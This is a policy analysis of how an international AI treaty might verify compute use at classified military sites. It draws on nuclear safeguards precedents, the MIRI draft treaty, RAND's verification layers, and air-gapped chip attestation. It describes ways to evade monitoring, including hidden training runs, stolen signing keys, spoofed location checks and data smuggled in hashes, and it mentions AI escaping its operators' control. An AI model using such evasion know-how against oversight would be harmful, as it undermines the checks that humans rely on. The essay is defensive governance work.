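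Under the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a state that wants to use the exemption must first tell the agency about the activity. It must also make clear that the use won't break any earlier promise to keep the material in peaceful use, and that the material won't go into nuclear weapons while safeguards are suspended. The two then negotiate an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, when or in what circumstances safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and of any exports. Safeguards resume once the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has to agree to the timing, procedures and reporting, but it doesn't approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

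Most of these duties have a plausible equivalent for AI chips.

| Nuclear material under paragraph 14 | Possible rule for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Promise not to make weapons with it | Promise not to use exempt chips for forbidden training |
| Arrangement on when safeguards are suspended | Record of when chips enter and leave an exempt site |
| Report of total quantity and composition | Report of the number and type of chips |
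| Report of exports | Report of chips sent to allies |
| Safeguards resume on return to peaceful use | Monitoring resumes when chips return to commercial use |
| No classified knowledge for the agency | No information about tasks, users or busy periods |

The table is good evidence that a declaration need not be an intolerable intrusion. The nuclear version was written during the Cold War for submarines, which are among a navy's most closely held secrets, and it still requires governments to report totals.

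The precedent has two large weaknesses, however. One is that the exempt material may go unchecked. Carlson (2021) notes that the ban on weapons still covers fuel in a naval reactor, but that the IAEA may have no way to verify that the fuel stays there. Rauf calls this a "safeguards gap" and warns that the agency could lose its continuous record of where the material is. Philippe (2014) described Iran's declared interest in naval reactors as one of the concerns about the paragraph.

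The other weakness is that no state has completed an arrangement under paragraph 14 in the more than fifty years since it was written, although three are now trying.

Australia is to get nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. In September 2026 the three governments told the IAEA's board that any arrangement Australia and the agency agreed on would come before the board, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). The case is especially sensitive because the fuel is weapons-grade uranium. A critical paper that the IAEA circulated to its members puts the amount at four tonnes, enough for 160 nuclear explosive devices.

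Brazil is building its own reactor and has proposed special inspection procedures that would keep data about the submarine's capabilities secret. Estadão's *Brasil não abre mão de sigilo de reator de submarino* reported in 2023 that the agency wanted to inspect the reactor the way it inspects civilian ones. The talks are still going on.

South Korea notified the agency in September 2026 that it wanted to begin, and the first technical meeting took place on 8 October. South Korea plans to use uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent, whereas weapons typically need more than 90 percent. The agency has promised to protect classified information while it works out how to verify the fuel, and the technical talks will continue through 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. A South Korean official told the newspaper that Washington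 would not supply nuclear material if these talks went badly. The United States could put similar pressure on most of its allies over AI chips, but not on China.

China has objected to both the Australian and the South Korean plans. On 18 November its ambassador, Li Song, argued that the IAEA's board and all its member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate this, as VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reported. An AI agreement would also have to settle who decides whether to accept a state's declaration. A rival could block an exempt site if every party had to approve it, but the other parties might not believe a decision that a small secretariat made in private.

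The United States and China have never needed paragraph 14. Both are recognised nuclear powers, so the NPT doesn't require inspection of their military material. Under a declared exemption for computing, the two strongest parties would have to accept a duty that nuclear law imposes only on weaker ones.

### How chips differ from fuel

Uranium in a submarine's reactor is hard to use for anything else. The navy would have to bring the submarine in and remove the fuel, and low-enriched fuel would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon. With an AI chip, an operator can switch from translating messages to training a model in minutes by loading a different program, and can switch back before an inspection. A promise that safeguards are suspended "only while" the chip does permitted work would therefore give little assurance.

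The speed of the switch matters less than it seems to, because the forbidden run still takes months on a cluster of moderate size. But outsiders get no warning during those months if they can't tell a cluster that is training from one that is answering questions.

A more serious difference is that model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied. If a state diverts a tonne of fuel, an inspector who measures what comes back can find the loss. With a classified cluster, a government could declare all 20,000 chips accurately, leave them in place, and still break the agreement by training a forbidden model on them and sending the weights out on a drive.

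Declarations about chips also go out of date faster. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that chips' computing per watt grows about 1.6 times a year. A site that kept replacing old chips with new ones could do about four times as much computing after three years on the same power supply, so a report would have to give the type of chip as well as the number. They also cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year, so an exemption that was harmless when the parties signed might not stay harmless, even if nobody added a chip. A 500-chip cluster, which would need nearly 16 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, could train an equally capable model in under two years if it used methods two years more advanced.

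### Whether the Pentagon would have to build anything

Military buyers chose commercial clouds for their scale, prices and steady supply of new equipment. The Pentagon might lose some of these advantages if an agreement forced it to build a separate system. Scher and Thiergart warn against assuming that states can't do something merely because companies avoid it to save money. Their warning is a fair answer to the claim that separation is impossible, but the Pentagon would object that separation is expensive and that its rival might not bear the same cost.

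A better reply from supporters of declared sites is that classified regions are already physically separate and the customer agencies already have lists of their locations. The proposal would therefore require declaring these sites, not building new ones.

How far this is true depends on what the classified and commercial systems share. If they share only an owner, a declaration is nearly enough, and the company would only have to record which chips went to which site.

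On a shared campus, the state would also have to mark a boundary and give each side its own electricity supply. The exempt side's supply could also limit how many chips it runs. At 1.3 kilowatts a chip, a 26-megawatt connection can't run more than 20,000 H100s at full power. Inspectors could check the size of the connection from outside the fence without recording when the chips were busy, as long as the site had no generators that could run it for long.

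The reply is weakest for shared buildings. Pentagon rules allow a secret system in a locked room inside a commercial data centre, and declaring that room wouldn't make the rest of the building easy to inspect. The owner would have to rewire the building, move the classified machines out, or accept less reliable monitoring of the commercial ones. No public record shows how many such rooms exist or how many AI chips they contain.

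Shared machines are less of a problem at the secret level, where the rules already forbid sharing them with commercial customers. But sensitive unclassified military work at IL5 can run in the same hall as commercial servers, and on the same machines as other federal work. If only classified sites were exempt, the Pentagon would have to let inspectors monitor those chips or move the work into a classified region. Moving it would require construction and enlarge the exemption.

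In their reply, supporters also leave out Scher and Thiergart's other proposal, to keep AI chips apart from ordinary computing. Classified regions run databases and storage as well as AI, so it would be hard to tell from even a separate region's power use how much AI it runs. Amazon or its competitors would have to put the AI chips in separate halls to fix that.

Small and mobile systems would need a different rule. The Pentagon's next cloud contract is expected to include portable data centres, which have no fixed site to declare. An agreement could ignore anything below a certain size. The catalogue mentions 1 megawatt, or roughly 1,000 H100s, as a possible threshold for registering a data centre. That many chips would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But Scher and Thiergart warn that new methods may let clusters of a few thousand chips at different sites train one model together,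 so the parties would need to limit the combined size of the exempt systems as well as the size of each one.

Much of the cost depends on timing, because a separate power connection or AI hall is far cheaper to include in a design than to add to a working secret facility. Amazon planned to start building its 1.3 gigawatts of government capacity only in 2026. The United States could require separate power connections and AI halls at new sites now, without waiting for a treaty or telling anyone how many chips the sites will hold.

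## The view that classified computing should be verified too

A government that declares every exempt chip can still train a forbidden model on those chips. People who take this risk seriously want an agreement to cover what classified chips are used for, as well as how many there are.

Their main argument is that a model that is dangerous because it could help design a pathogen or escape its operators' control is just as dangerous on an army's chips as on a company's. This is most convincing for loss of control. A state can tolerate a weapon that a rival controls because it can deter the rival, but deterrence doesn't work on a model that nobody controls.

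The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, holds a strong form of this belief. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Anyone who accepts that has little reason to exempt the military. The argument is weaker for people who mainly fear terrorists or careless companies, since a closely guarded military cluster might be safer than a commercial one.

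Supporters also worry that mutual suspicion could cause the agreement to collapse even if both sides were complying. Each government would know that its own armed forces were keeping to the limits, but it would have to guess about its rival's. If China suspected that a secret American project was close to a breakthrough, it would see its own restraint as reckless, and American planners would reason the same way about China.

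### A draft treaty without a military exemption

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what MIRI's treaty might look like. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The halt might last for decades.

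The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of a finished model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. New training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of the chips in these clusters, with their locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. None of these rules has an exception for classified sites.

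The limits are so low that even a small exemption would matter. At the rate used earlier, the 500-chip cluster that was too slow to be a concern would reach 10^24 FLOP in 58 days, and the hypothetical company's 20,000 exempt chips would reach it in 35 hours. The developer that tuned its model on intelligence reports with 10^24 FLOP would have used ten times the limit on further training.

Scher and colleagues relax the checks for sensitive sites. Article VII would let the treaty's technical body use more automated instruments there and give foreign inspectors less physical access. They expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but conclude that the parties would still have to verify that nobody used these data centres for dangerous AI work. They also concede that different rules for different sites might look unfair. A government could presumably also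 exploit the lighter rules by calling more of its data centres sensitive.

But automated instruments aren't yet good enough. The same article requires a state to switch off any AI chips whose use the technical body can't adequately verify. Scher and colleagues think states would probably have to choose between continuous on-site monitoring and a shutdown until better instruments exist. If the treaty took effect today, the Pentagon might have to admit Chinese inspectors to its classified regions or turn off the AI chips in them.

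In practice, it could probably avoid both. At first, the treaty's Executive Council would consist only of the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The draft also allows challenge inspections, which give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either government could block an inspection of its own sites.

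A government that vetoed an inspection to protect an innocent secret would still be taking a serious risk. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could presume a state is violating the agreement if it refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The MIRI draft also authorises states to act on credible evidence of a violation, with military strikes as a last resort.

### What the six layers observe

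The RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues describes methods in much more detail. Besides checking for false declarations and undeclared uses, inspectors would test whether the declared work complied with the rules. A cheating state would choose the check it was most likely to beat, so the regime is only about as strong as its weakest check.

Each of the six layers is meant to make all these checks by itself, with the others as backup. The table's last column is a judgement about classified sites, based on what each layer requires.

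| Layer | What it observes | What it depends on | At a classified site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data that a chip ran | Chips that report honestly on themselves | Needs consent; could expose the most |
| Network taps | Samples of the traffic between chips | Devices vetted by both sides, and readable traffic | Needs consent; could expose data |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Vetted sensors, and separate computers to check the declared work | Needs consent; exposes busy periods |
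| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff choose to report | Safe contact with the verifier | Possible, but riskier for staff |
| Interviews | Violations that staff reveal when questioned | Access to staff | Needs consent |
| National intelligence | What spies, intercepted signals and hacking reveal | The rival's own capabilities | Works without consent |

Only the first layer relies on the AI chips themselves. The last three depend largely on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini named 1,254. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, visits to suspected sites and suppliers' records as supplements, because a determined state could evade them or because they provide only part of an answer.

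None of the three technical layers is ready. Current chips' security features are unlikely to withstand attacks by a capable state, and manufacturers would have to redesign neighbouring hardware for taps to capture all the traffic between chips. Sensors could be fitted to existing chips, but they give only estimates, and precise estimates might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. This is a problem for the MIRI draft, which would rely most heavily on automated methods at the sites where governments are least willing to admit people.

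The RAND design is also for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times MIRI's limit. A training run could therefore break the MIRI treaty and still be too small for the six layers to detect reliably.

### Which layers would survive secrecy

National intelligence is the only layer that needs no cooperation from the inspected state or its staff. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000. They also expect even classified programmes to have bought chips through suppliers whose records inspectors can trace. Most of this evidence concerns the location and number of chips, so it would support an agreement based on declared sites just as well. Finding out what the chips are computing would usually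 take a spy, a successful hack or an informant.

Scher and colleagues rely on informants in places where a rival can't gather intelligence, such as military facilities. Their draft would cancel any contract that stops staff from reporting violations, forbid governments to prosecute them for reporting, and offer them and their families asylum. For an engineer with a security clearance, these protections would override some of the strictest secrecy rules a government has.

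It might still produce few informants. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could confine a violation to a small group of well-vetted people and keep them under surveillance, which is roughly how a classified programme already works. They also expect that AI may reduce the number of engineers needed, and so the number of potential informants.

The three technical layers could physically operate at a classified site. Taps and sensors don't need an internet connection, and the RAND design favours keeping them offline so that they can't easily leak information. The obstacle is getting a government's permission to install them. A government might accept power sensors first, because they don't capture the contents of messages or documents. But they would still show when a cluster was busy, and inspectors could learn little from a power reading unless they knew what work the chips were supposed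 to be doing.

Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster" for checking that work without letting the verifier steal it. The verifier supplies, guards and operates a small set of computers, while the inspected state watches the operators and controls everything that leaves the room. The state brings in its model, code and data, and the verifier reruns random parts of the declared work to see whether the results match. Only a small amount of information comes out, perhaps just "compliant" or "not compliant".

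This might be good protection for a company, but an intelligence agency would have to load secret data onto machines from a rival and trust its own guards to stop every leak. If the agency used harmless data for some tests, those tests would not check the work that mattered.

### A national verifier

Under a softer version of this view, a national body with cleared staff would inspect classified sites, so no foreigners would need to enter, and would tell the other parties only whether each site complied. In the United States, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency already oversees classified work at private firms, and its officials could do something similar.

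The MIRI draft gives a domestic agency a comparable role in enforcing its limits on AI research. Each state would police its own researchers, but American and Chinese officials could also interview them and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues don't rely on the domestic agency alone, because they assume even willing parties won't trust each other.

A rival would have little reason to believe the national body's reports. Baker and colleagues suggest that, in an agreement between the United States and China, a country with weaker intelligence services could rely on each side to spy on the other, because each would want to catch the other's violations. By the same reasoning, an American agency would have little motive to expose the American government. The agency's report would be a single word, and China would have no way to tell if it was false.

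The body could still be useful inside its own country. It might catch violations the government had not ordered, such as one by a contractor in Secret-East. It would also mean more people knew about any violation, and one of them might disclose it. A rival might give the body's reports some weight if they agreed with outside evidence, such as the number of chips delivered to the site.

A trusted cluster could also give a one-word answer, but the rival would control the computers that produced it. A national verifier would ask the rival to accept the conclusion of people it couldn't question.

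### Whether any state would agree

The most common objection to verifying classified computing is that no military power would allow it. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. The current dialogue between the United States and China supports the objection, because its published plans don't include inspecting commercial data centres, let alone secret ones.

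Supporters answer with the history of arms control. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared weapons. Baker and colleagues point out that they did so despite the risk that an enemy would use the locations as targets. The two countries also carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. Each side shared almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment the other needed to play it back. In nuclear inspections generally, the host's representatives accompany the inspectors at all times.

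The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, departing vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile, but they couldn't enter the vehicles or the plants.

This history is good evidence that rivals will accept foreign inspectors at secret sites, but those inspectors had an easier task than inspectors under an AI agreement would have. They could find a violation by finding a missile, whereas finding a chip doesn't show how it has been used. The INF inspectors also watched a boundary, so the arrangement is at least as good a precedent for declared sites. Sharing flight data is a closer parallel to sharing records from chips, because the data showed how a secret system performed. But the data came from tests, and a classified cluster may be supporting live operations.

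An AI agreement might need a similarly narrow question, such as whether the cables in a classified cluster are fast enough for large-scale training. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any data or learning when the chips were busy. The check would be incomplete, because engineers could replace the cables after the inspectors left and new methods might train models over slower connections. An agency that wanted to tune models on its own documents might also refuse a limit on cable speed.

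Scher and colleagues don't expect states to accept full verification at once. In one path they sketch, the United States and China first track chips and make limited declarations. The two countries then set up secure channels between senior officials and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres. They test ways of verifying chip use only after that. The incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps, but neither government has announced a declaration of its chips.

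## Whether chips behind an air gap can be attested

Verifying classified computing requires evidence from machines with no outside connection. AI chips can already produce signed evidence about themselves, which their owners use to detect tampering. The usual procedure runs over a network, but only some of its steps need one.

### Attestation over a network

To check that a chip is genuine and runs the manufacturer's unmodified software, a verifier sends it a nonce, which is an unpredictable random number. The chip then measures its low-level software by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. It signs the measurements and the nonce together, using a private key stored inside the chip. The owner couldn't have recorded this answer in advance, because it includes the nonce.

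The verifier checks the signature against the chip's certificate, in which the manufacturer vouches for the key, and asks the manufacturer whether it has revoked the certificate, as it might if someone had stolen the key. Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that genuine software should produce. A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists much the same steps for the company's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100.

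Nvidia has automated the procedure in Fleet Intelligence, a free service for owners and renters of its data-centre chips. According to Nvidia, a small program on each server collects the signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, which returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand. The service supports attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two generations after Hopper, so owners of Hopper chips such as the H100 get monitoring but not attestation.

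Passing attestation would not show that a chip had complied with a treaty, because the measurements cover only its firmware and driver. A chip that trained a forbidden model on genuine firmware would pass. The certificates also lead back to Nvidia, so China would have to trust an American company's signature on chips inside an American secret region, even though Washington might be able to make the company certify a fake chip. American inspectors would have the same doubt about a Chinese manufacturer. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features inside the chips. One of the research tasks they list is finding a way to check a scan of a finished chip against its design files, so that a rival would not have to trust the maker.

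### Location checks by signal delay

A chip's private key can also help to show where the chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with the key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and signals in glass fibre cover only about 200. If a server in Singapore gets an answer after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Beijing, which is 4,500 kilometres away and would need at least 30 milliseconds.

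The owner can delay an answer but can't speed it up, so a chip can appear farther from a server than it is, but not nearer. With several servers, the verifier can narrow the chip's location to the area where all the distance limits overlap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the idea, concludes that the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

Location verification that relies on a chip's key fails if the owner extracts the key and puts it in another device near the server, which then answers for the missing chip. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by quirks of its hardware instead of a key. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests, but at a site with 100,000 chips, even one error in 10,000 would mean ten misidentified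 chips in every round.

For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He and two colleagues had compared five kinds of location check and found that only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. But the simulations concerned exported chips, which smugglers may have moved anywhere. A distant server can't exchange timed signals with chips behind an air gap, so inspection is the only adequate check left.

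| Step | Does it need a live connection? | Substitute behind an air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation: verifier sends a nonce | Yes | A courier or an inward one-way link |
| Attestation: chip measures its software and signs | No | None needed |
| Attestation: verifier checks that the certificate is still valid | Yes, for a current answer | A dated copy of the answer |
| Attestation: verifier compares the reference values | No, after a download | A signed copy on site |
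| Attestation: result reaches the verifier | Yes | A courier or an outward one-way link |
| Location: server sends a challenge and chip answers | Yes | A machine inside the building |
| Location: server times the round trip | Yes | The same machine, over much shorter distances |
| Location: verifier combines several limits | No, after the measurements | Inspectors who know where the machine is |

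A machine inside the building could time a signal's round trip to each chip. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a round trip of one microsecond puts the chip within 150 metres of the machine. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had moved the machine, but at a declared site they would already know the address and would only need to confirm that the chips were still there.

### The Chip Security Act

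Congress may soon require some form of location check for exported chips. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act would oblige the Commerce Department to require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

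The version that a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year and accepts several kinds of mechanism, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories", which would suit an air-gapped site. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so an owner could hide the evidence before the auditors arrived. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a supporter's defence of the bill, it also must not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area.

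The industry has given mixed accounts of whether the requirements can be met. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

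Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. Nvidia first announced its monitoring software as an opt-in service but will now require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also make physical checks after delivery.

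None of this would apply to classified regions in the United States, because the committee text covers only chips sent to a foreign country or moved within one. Nvidia will also gain most of its experience from connected chips held by paying customers, who are much less able to cheat than a government that controls the building.

### Nonces, certificates and logs without a network

The simplest way to attest chips without a network connection is to put the verifier's machine inside the air gap. Nvidia offers a program that checks a chip's measurements against reference values on the owner's premises, but it still fetches those values and the certificate's status from Nvidia's cloud, according to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. Intel says its own service for attesting Nvidia chips relies on Nvidia's cloud in the same way.

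Reference values are easy to bring in. Nvidia publishes them as documents that it can sign, as an IETF page on its distribution service shows, so someone can download them and carry them across the gap. A certificate's status is harder because it can change. A status reply saved on Monday will still show the certificate as valid if a thief copies its key on Tuesday. The example status request in Nvidia's *API Documentation* leaves out the optional nonce, so nothing in the reply ties it to the time of the request. An owner could save a favourable reply and present it until it expired.

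Nvidia's Trust Outpost stores both kinds of data on site for air-gapped customers. *Customer-Managed Attestation* gives few details about it and directs customers to Nvidia for an agreement. The product is meant for owners who want to verify their own chips. Under a treaty, the owner might be cheating, so inspectors would have to bring in the status data themselves or insist that it have a recent date.

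A courier can carry a nonce in on a drive and bring the signed answers out. The verifier then knows only that the chips signed it sometime between the two trips. That would be enough to show that 20,000 chips were in the building this week, but not what they were doing at any particular time.

A one-way link is faster. It has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data physically cannot return. An inward link could deliver a public random number each day, which the chips would include in whatever they signed, and an outward link could deliver the results. Together the two links would carry data both ways, as an ordinary connection does, but guards could examine each direction separately. Hackers cannot get in through an outward link, but it does not stop secrets from leaving.

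Sealed logs need no permanent link, because a device records what the chips do and inspectors read the record when they visit. Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so anyone who deleted or changed one would break the chain. Nvidia (2026) says its monitoring program has an offline mode that writes readings to local files, but these are ordinary files on a server the owner controls. An inspector could rely on them only if a tamper-resistant device had signed each entry as the chip produced it.

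### Licences renewed by hand

Inspectors could also limit how much a chip does instead of recording it. In the offline-licensing design that James Petrie published in 2024, a chip's firmware would stop it from working unless it had a current licence from a regulator. The licence would be a small signed file for one chip, and a counter in the chip would prevent its owner from using the file twice.

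Licences for the hypothetical company's 20,000 exempt chips, at 256 bytes each, would fill about 5 megabytes, and an official could bring them in on a disk. Running all year, these chips could perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the licences allowed them only 9 × 10^25 FLOP a year between them, each chip could run at full speed for 130 days a year, and the cluster could not complete a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP within that year. A government could still spread one run over two years' licences.

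Offline licences leak almost nothing, because the only information that has to cross the air gap travels inward. But they let an outsider stop a military computer by withholding a licence file, and a government would be reluctant to accept that from an ally, let alone a rival. The owner also has the chips and could take its time attacking the firmware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found offline licensing in three. They value it because it would reduce the need for on-site inspectors, although their analysis deliberately leaves out sovereignty.

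### Guarded chips and network taps

Petrie and colleagues also proposed a more flexible device in 2024, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), and published another paper on it in 2025. Scher and Thiergart explain that a secure processor would sit beside each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip exchanged data with. The two would share an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Since the processor applies the rules itself, it needs no outside connection.

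In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That time has passed, and Koopmanschap and Barten still call it an open question whether devices outside the chip can verify every kind of chip that lacks its own security features.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes using network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, to record fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a cluster, so that the owner can't later invent a different history of its use. A verifier could then check the owner's account of the work against the record. The paper offers this record as raw evidence and doesn't address whether the work was allowed or whether the owner has hidden chips elsewhere.

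A device in the cables could also slow the traffic down, which would build the cable-speed check into the hardware. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would be enough for the text a finished model reads and writes, but not for the updates chips exchange when they train a model together.

Training a model requires far more bandwidth between groups of chips than running one does. Suppose a group handles 100,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each. It needs a link of 400 kilobytes a second. If the same chips joined others to train a model with 200 billion parameters, one full set of updates at 2 bytes each would come to 400 gigabytes, and the link would need more than 11 days to carry it. Training takes many thousands of such exchanges. Limiting the link's speed would not require any report to leave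 the site. However, engineers have found ways to exchange updates less often and to compress them, so the limit would need revision as these methods improved.

### How much the evidence could leak

Other methods do need to send something out. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, as many as the planned federal "AI factories", and each chip emits a 32-byte hash of its activity every hour. The site sends out 2.4 million hashes, or about 77 megabytes, every day. That is enough space for 38,400 pages of text at 2,000 bytes a page.

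Hashes and well-encrypted text both look like random bytes, so an insider could replace some of the hashes with encrypted secrets, and a guard checking the output would see no difference. Stealing a large model this way would be slow, since 400 gigabytes of weights would take more than 14 years. But a list of a thousand names, at 30 bytes each, would fit into 938 hashes, about one in every 2,600 that left the site that day.

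A cleared official could catch such a substitution by recomputing every hash from the original record before releasing the hashes. But if the records are simple, the foreign verifier can learn their contents by hashing likely guesses until one matches. Engineers normally prevent this by adding secret random bytes to each record. An insider could then try different random bytes until the hash began with a few characters of the message he wanted to send, and the hash would still pass the official's check.

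If the site instead sent a one-kilobyte signed total each day, its output would shrink by a factor of about 77,000. A year's messages would fill fewer than 200 pages, and an official could read nearly all of the text, because each message would contain little more than a date, a number and a signature. Some signature schemes allow only one valid signature per message, and using one of them would leave no room to hide data in the signature.

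Total compute is much weaker evidence, however, because it can rule out a forbidden training run only if all the site's work together stays under the limit. At the rate used earlier, 100,000 busy chips pass 10^26 FLOP after 29 days. After that, the total could have come from a forbidden training run or from a month of answering questions.

Even a daily total would show when the agency was busy. Reporting only a yearly total would avoid this, but the rival might have to wait months before seeing anything unusual.

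As a compromise, the hashes can stay inside the site. Software combines them into a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single 32-byte hash remains. Only this final hash leaves the building each day, but it commits the site to all 2.4 million records, because a change to any of them would produce a different final hash. Visiting inspectors could pick a record at random and use 22 other hashes from the tree, 704 bytes in total, to confirm that the record belonged to it. A year of record hashes takes up 28 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

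At the assumed rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 8 percent of the site's chip-hours in a year, however the operators spread it out. Inspectors who drew 37 records at random would therefore have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one from the run, but they would still have to recognise it. They can use the tree to confirm that nobody has changed a record since the day it was made, but the record could have been false from the start. To check, someone would have to rerun the work with the agency's secret model and data. Otherwise, inspectors would have to trust the device that made the record.

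### The security officer and the verifier

A security officer at a classified site has to assume that somebody will use any outgoing message to carry secrets. The officer therefore wants messages to be short, predictable and readable, and prefers to delay them. A treaty verifier has to assume that the site's owner is cheating, and wants prompt, detailed answers to questions the owner couldn't foresee, so that nobody has time to prepare them.

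The verifier and the officer also disagree about control. The verifier wants a sealed device whose output the owner can't change. This alarms the officer, who could stop a suspicious message only by breaking the arrangement, which the other side would probably see as a sign of cheating.

The two sides also distrust each other's hardware. An American officer might worry that a device from China contains a hidden transmitter, while a Chinese verifier might worry that a device from the United States is designed to report false data. The two governments could order more devices than they need, let each side take some apart at random, and install the rest. This would reveal faults built in at the factory, but not what the host did to a device afterwards. The verifier would want to take a used device home and examine it for tampering, but the officer would want to destroy it because it had spent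 months beside secret data and might have stored some. Pentagon rules already require providers to make the data on discarded equipment irretrievable.

A joint examination inside the building might satisfy both, if the device never left. The verifier would then have to bring its laboratory equipment into the air-gapped building, and the officer would have to decide whether that equipment could leave.

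### What the evidence means for each view

The air gap is not a strong argument for exempting classified chips from an agreement, because every step of attestation has some offline substitute. Supporters of an exemption can point out that the monitoring tools now on sale mostly assume a connection, and that timed location checks from a distance are impossible without one. But they have a much stronger argument in what a rival could learn, as the leakage figures show.

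Existing technology best suits proposals that would let states keep exempt computing secret but require them to declare it and keep it separate. These proposals require confirming how many chips are present, which attestation does fairly well. Inspectors at the edge of a site could send in a nonce, have every chip sign it, and have a machine that both sides had vetted count the valid signatures and report only the total. If 19,400 of 20,000 declared chips returned valid signatures, the government would have to explain the other 600. The count would be reliable only if nobody had copied the signing keys and the inspectors chose when to run the check. Older chips without good attestation would need to be counted by hand.

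The technology to verify what classified chips do isn't ready. Attesting a chip's firmware doesn't show what the chip is computing, and the methods that might show this are still designs or have passed only small tests. Limits on link speed are the most promising exception, if agencies would accept them.

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. A useful trial could run without real secrets, on an unclassified cluster of about 2,000 chips behind an air gap. One team would run the site and try to hide a forbidden training run that used 8 percent of the cluster's chip-hours. A second team, with an insider at the site, would try to smuggle planted documents out through the verification channel. The verifiers would receive one kilobyte of data a day and could make a fixed number of spot checks inside the building.

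If they caught the hidden run in at least 19 out of 20 trials and none of the documents got out, governments could no longer reject verification by arguing that it must leak secrets. If they needed megabytes of data a day to succeed, negotiators would do better to settle for counting chips at declared sites.

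## Whether training could move into classified facilities unnoticed

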